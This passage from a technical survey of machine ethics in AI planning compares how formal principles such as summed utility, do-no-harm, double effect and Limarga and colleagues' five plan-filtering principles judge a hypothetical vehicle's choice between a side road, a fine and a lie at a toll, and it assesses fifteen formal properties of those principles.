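| Ranked temporal values | side road | fine | lie |
| Hard prohibition | side road | fine | nothing permissible |

Ethical rules, ordered violations and temporal values give the same results throughout because all three use the same ranking. The hard prohibition also gives these results, except when lying is the only option left, in which case the passengers stay at home.

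The result for temporal values also depends on the goal being compulsory. If arrival is instead a desire ranked just below honesty, as Grandi and colleagues allow, the vehicle stays at home when lying is the only way to arrive. If arrival also ranks below avoiding a fine, the vehicle abandons the goal as soon as the side road closes.

With summed utility, closing the side road can change whether the vehicle lies. If *x* is the penalty for lying, the totals are 10 for taking the side road, 9 for accepting the fine and 15 − *x* for lying. When *x* is between 5 and 6, the vehicle takes the side road if it is open and lies if it is closed. It accepts the fine only if the side road is closed and *x* is greater than 6, the penalty for the fine.

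Do-no-harm forbids the plan with the fine because the model gives `has_fine` a negative utility. But a fine costs the passengers money without wronging anybody, so a modeller might reasonably set its utility to 0. Do-no-harm would then permit the plan, and the plan's total utility would rise from 9 to 15, so the summed-utility planner would also switch from the lie to the fine. In Lindner and colleagues' framework, one number represents both how undesirable a fact is and whether it counts as a harm.

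### The same lie as a means or a side effect

Do-no-instrumental-harm permits the lie, which is the most surprising result in the table. The lie counts as a side effect because no later action has `lied` among its preconditions. Double effect also permits the plan, since the lie meets that principle's other four conditions. A planner that chose the permissible plan with the highest utility would therefore lie under either principle.

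The verdicts depend on what opens the barrier in the model. In the second version below, identity B opens it only because the operator believes the lie. The third version keeps this condition and adds that identity A opens the barrier only because the vehicle has accepted the fine.

| What opens the barrier | Highway with fine | Highway with lie |
|---|---|---|
| presenting either identity | permissible | permissible |
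| presenting A, or the operator's false belief about B | permissible | impermissible |
| accepting the fine, or the operator's false belief about B | impermissible | impermissible |

The vehicle takes the same four actions on the highway in every version, and the two plans still total 9 and 13. Summed utility and the ethical rules give the same results as before. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle gives three different sets of verdicts, although neither it nor the utilities have changed.

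The second version is probably the most natural, since the fine is merely a consequence of the vehicle identifying itself. But the talk doesn't rule out the third. If the fine is the price of using the highway, paying it is a means of getting there.

A modeller who wants double effect to forbid the lie could instead give `present_toll_id(B)` a negative utility, which makes the plan fail the condition that no action is bad in itself. Do-no-instrumental-harm would still permit the plan. This fix is simple, but the program then encodes the modeller's judgement that the lie is wrong instead of deriving it.

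### Five principles that filter plans

One dilemma can show that principles differ, but not how they behave in general. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) object that most researchers formalise ethical principles by intuition and don't compare them formally. They define five principles and prove which of fifteen general properties each satisfies.

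They use the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation records the actions performed since the start. The expression do(*a*, *s*) refers to the situation after performing action *a* in situation *s*. Axioms specify when each action is possible and which fluents it changes. Two different plans always lead to different situations, but they lead to the same state if every fluent has the same value after both.

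Each principle is a function that takes a set of admissible plans Π and returns the permissible ones. Every admissible plan is executable and reaches a goal assumed to be ethically acceptable. Two principles use a goodness score for states, and the other three use a list of harmful facts. The hospital results in this table are again new calculations, which use the talk's utilities as goodness scores and treat `has_fine` and `lied` as harmful facts.

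| Principle | When a plan is permissible | All three plans | Side road closed | Only the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | no admissible plan ends in a better state | lie | lie | lie |
| Hedonism | it ends in a better state than it began | all | both | lie |
| No New Harm | it adds no harm that another admissible plan avoids | side road | none | lie |
| Remove Harm | it leaves no initial harm that another admissible plan removes | all | both | lie |
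| Harm Avoidance | it ends with no harm that another admissible plan avoids | side road | none | lie |

("Hedonism" usually means the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Here it means that a plan must bring some improvement.)

No New Harm sounds like the do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues, but the two disagree when the vehicle can reach its goal only by lying. Do-no-harm forbids the lie because the vehicle could leave it out. No New Harm excuses any harm that all admissible plans share, and staying at home is not admissible because it doesn't reach the goal, so the lie is permitted. An agent can therefore do something terrible without violating No New Harm if its goal requires it.

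Limarga and colleagues illustrate the principles with a robot in a burning building. It can evacuate the employees, extinguish the fire or call the fire department. The employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the damage grows until it extinguishes the fire. If injuries and damage count equally, No New Harm permits the five plans that begin with evacuating the employees, and Remove Harm permits the five that begin with extinguishing the fire. Harm Avoidance permits no plan, because the robot can take only one action first.

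If safety comes first and damage only decides between equally safe plans, the utilitarian robot evacuates the employees and then extinguishes the fire. This is the same lexicographic comparison that ethical rules use. Hedonism permits no plan in any of the published versions. When only safety counts, for example, nobody is hurt at the start, so a plan that saves everyone doesn't improve on the initial state. This is a strange result for a rescue, and a good reason to compare a plan with what would otherwise have happened instead of with the initial state.

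### Fifteen properties

Eight of the properties come from the ethics literature, and the other seven come from social choice theory, which studies how to choose from a set of options, as in an election. The last column below is a new calculation for a planner that returns every plan with the best list of feature scores. "No" means that at least one set of rules breaks the property, even if others satisfy it.

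| Property | What it requires | Principles that satisfy it | Guaranteed by ranked features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | plans with the same final state get the same verdict | all five | no |
| Maximal Welfare | no available plan has more goodness than a permissible one | Utilitarianism | no |
| Aggregationism | a plan with at least as much goodness as a permissible one is permissible | Utilitarianism, Hedonism | no |
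| Independence | a permissible plan stays permissible whatever the alternatives | Hedonism | no |
| Beneficence | a permissible plan improves on the initial state | Hedonism | no |
| Positive Responsibility | plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No New Harm | no |
| Negative Responsibility | plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove Harm | no |
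| Harmlessness | a plan is permissible if a permissible plan has all of its harms | No New Harm, Remove Harm, Harm Avoidance | no |
| Consistency Preservation | if there are any plans, at least one is permissible | Utilitarianism | yes |
| Iteration | applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | all five | yes |
| Cut | removing impermissible plans leaves the permissible ones permissible | all five | yes |
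| Aizerman | removing impermissible plans makes no other plan permissible | Utilitarianism, Hedonism | yes |
| Chernoff | removing other plans leaves a permissible plan permissible | all five | yes |
| Sen | if two sets share a plan permissible in both, any plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | all five | yes |
| Arrow | if a permissible plan survives a removal, the verdicts on all remaining plans stay the same | all five | yes |

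The published theorem lists only four properties for Hedonism, but the accompanying table adds Iteration and the five properties below it. The table is right because Hedonism compares each plan only with the initial state, so removing other plans can't affect the verdict.

Ranked features satisfy all seven properties from social choice theory because a plan's scores depend only on the plan itself. Taking other plans away never changes the order of those that remain. (Consistency Preservation also requires that a best plan exists, which rewards for repeated courtesies can prevent.)

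The rules can attach features to almost anything, so they guarantee none of the eight ethical properties, but the designer can secure some by restricting the rules. If every rule has the trigger `final`, plans with the same final state get the same features, so Consequential Equivalence holds. If the only features are bad ones that correspond to the harms in the final state, Harmlessness holds too.

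A rule against the act of lying violates Consequential Equivalence. On the highway with three tolls, a vehicle that lies once and accepts two fines ends in the same state as one that lies twice and accepts one fine. If features count each time they occur, the plan with one lie is better. A designer needs rules that can make this distinction to express deontological ideas, though a consequentialist would object that the outcomes are identical.

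### What the counterexamples mean for a planner

Independence fails for Utilitarianism in the hospital dilemma. If the side road and the fine are the only plans, the side road is permissible because it scores 10 points and the fine scores 9. When the lie, which scores 13, is also available, the side road is no longer permissible. Ranked features also violate Independence, since the fine is permissible only when the side road is closed. A designer should not want Independence, because any planner that looks for the least bad option has to consider the alternatives.

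Aizerman is more useful as a warning. With the side road closed, No New Harm forbids both the fine and the lie because each plan avoids the other's harm. If the toll then refuses identity A, the vehicle loses an impermissible option and the lie becomes permissible. Ranked features do not produce this reversal because they already permit the fine when the side road closes.

For the three harm principles, Aizerman can fail only when no plan was permissible to begin with. Otherwise, some permissible plan survives the removal, and Arrow then implies that all the verdicts stay the same. A designer who uses these principles should therefore check what the planner does after it finds no permissible plan. If it discards some options and tries again, it may approve a plan it has just rejected.

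Voting on plans by Copeland's rule (one point for a win, half for a tie) can violate the Arrow property. Suppose that plan X beats plan Y on more norms than it loses on, while plan Z ties with both. X gets 1.5 points, Z gets 1 and Y gets 0.5, so only X is best. If Y becomes impossible, X and Z get half a point each and are equally good, although nothing about either plan has changed. Three plans in the published example of data transfers between servers have this pattern.

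A planner that allows incomparable plans also violates Arrow, but the violation is easier to defend. For example, a designer might put honesty, avoiding a fine and promptness in a single set under Grandi and colleagues' qualitative ordering. If the side road has a free lane and a lane that brings a fine, the free lane is better than the lane with the fine, but neither is comparable with taking the highway and lying. When the free lane closes, the lane with the fine becomes permissible alongside the lie. The lane with the fine was impermissible before only because a better plan of the same kind existed, so the new verdict is reasonable. Arrow is a sensible requirement for a complete ranking, but it is too strong for a designer who can't rank some of the values.

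### What the properties can establish

Limarga and colleagues write that a principle is well defined if and only if it satisfies all its distinguishing properties. For Utilitarianism, these are Consequential Equivalence, Maximal Welfare and Aggregationism. They hope other researchers will use the properties to validate their own definitions.

That standard is too weak. A principle that forbids every plan satisfies all three, because each one imposes a restriction only if some plan is permissible. This useless principle satisfies fourteen of the fifteen properties and fails only Consistency Preservation, so the number of properties a principle satisfies doesn't measure its quality.

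Limarga and colleagues acknowledge that they have no representation result, which would prove that only one principle has a given list of properties. There is a short proof of one for Utilitarianism if there is always a best plan. Consistency Preservation requires some plan to be permissible, and Maximal Welfare requires that plan to have the highest goodness available. Aggregationism then makes every other plan with the same goodness permissible, and Maximal Welfare excludes the rest. Any principle with these three properties therefore permits exactly the plans that Utilitarianism permits.

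The argument shows that a program chooses the plans with the highest goodness score, but not that the score measures anyone's welfare. Limarga and colleagues introduce Aggregationism as the idea that general welfare is the sum of individual welfare, but the formal version includes neither people nor addition, so a goodness function that counted only the driver's comfort would also satisfy it.

### Where ethics enters the search

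Surveys of the field usually sort systems in other ways. *Computational Machine Ethics* separates the source of ethical guidance, the method of decision and the evaluation. It divides the sources into general rules, rules for a particular domain, consequences, virtues, and examples collected from experts or the public. This helps readers find research on a given moral theory but is less helpful for comparing planners. For example, the 2017 modular framework by Berreby and colleagues appears under six headings, including Kant's categorical imperative and act utilitarianism, because its users can replace one theory with another.

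The following table instead compares the frameworks by how they work.

| Framework | What gets an ethical label | What triggers the label | What settles a conflict | Effect on the search | Implementation and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed utility | values of fluents | an action produces the value, or it holds at the end | addition | rules out actions at each step | a program for the trolley dilemma, no experiment |
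| Ethical rules | the plan | an operator or a state, under a condition | ranks of features | guides it, after compilation | Principles2Plan; tests of drafted rules in nine scenarios |
| ETHAN | the plan | the external planner's judgement | violations counted from the worst rank down | none, selects from proposed plans | four properties verified in a simulated emergency |
| Lindner and colleagues' causal tests | facts and actions | removing part of the plan changes the outcome | any failed condition forbids the plan | none, checks finished plans | complexity proofs; an explanation study of simpler versions with 245 people |
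| Ranked temporal values | the plan's history | a formula holds or fails | ranked sets of values | defines the best plan | complexity proofs |
| Hard prohibition | states or operators | a forbidden fact or act | the planner finds no plan, or relaxes the norm | removes options | a simulated warehouse patrol |
| Legal and ethical checkers | actions and plans | an action breaks a law, or a plan does worse on an ethical norm | rejection, then voting or a strict order | none, filters finished plans | eight data-transfer scenarios |
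| SLEEC rules during execution | the robot's duties | conditions in the sensor data | exceptions in the rule | none, overrides planned tasks | 750 random situations and a demonstration on a robot |

In the hospital dilemma, it hardly matters whether ethics guides the search or only filters the results, because there are just three possible plans. But suppose the side road is closed and the highway has ten tolls, each with a choice of two identities. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans contains no lie. If a planner without ethical guidance picked 16 plans at random, they would include the honest one 1.6% of the time. Even a perfect ethical filter would usually be left with only dishonest plans, a problem that compiled ethical rules can avoid.

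A hard prohibition also guides the search, but it represents a norm as if it were a physical constraint. Jones and Wray separate physical constraints, such as a vehicle's maximum speed, from norms, such as a speed limit, which the vehicle could break. If a designer enforces honesty by deleting `present_toll_id(B)`, the planner can no longer distinguish a lie it must not tell from a barrier it can't drive through. *Computational Machine Ethics* repeats the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent, such as a cash machine, behaves honestly because its programmers left it no other way to behave, while an explicit agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them. The vehicle without the operator is only an implicit ethical agent, even though it may drive the same route as a vehicle with an ethical rule against lying.

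The last column of the table can't be used to judge which framework works best, because the researchers measured different things on different problems. Nallur found no agreement on how to validate machine ethics objectively. Many researchers instead count an implementation as a success if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. Such a success is weak evidence for any framework with adjustable ranks or weights, because a designer can adjust them until the framework produces the expected plan. A fairer comparison would fix the rules, ranks and utilities first, then run every framework on situations its designers had not seen.
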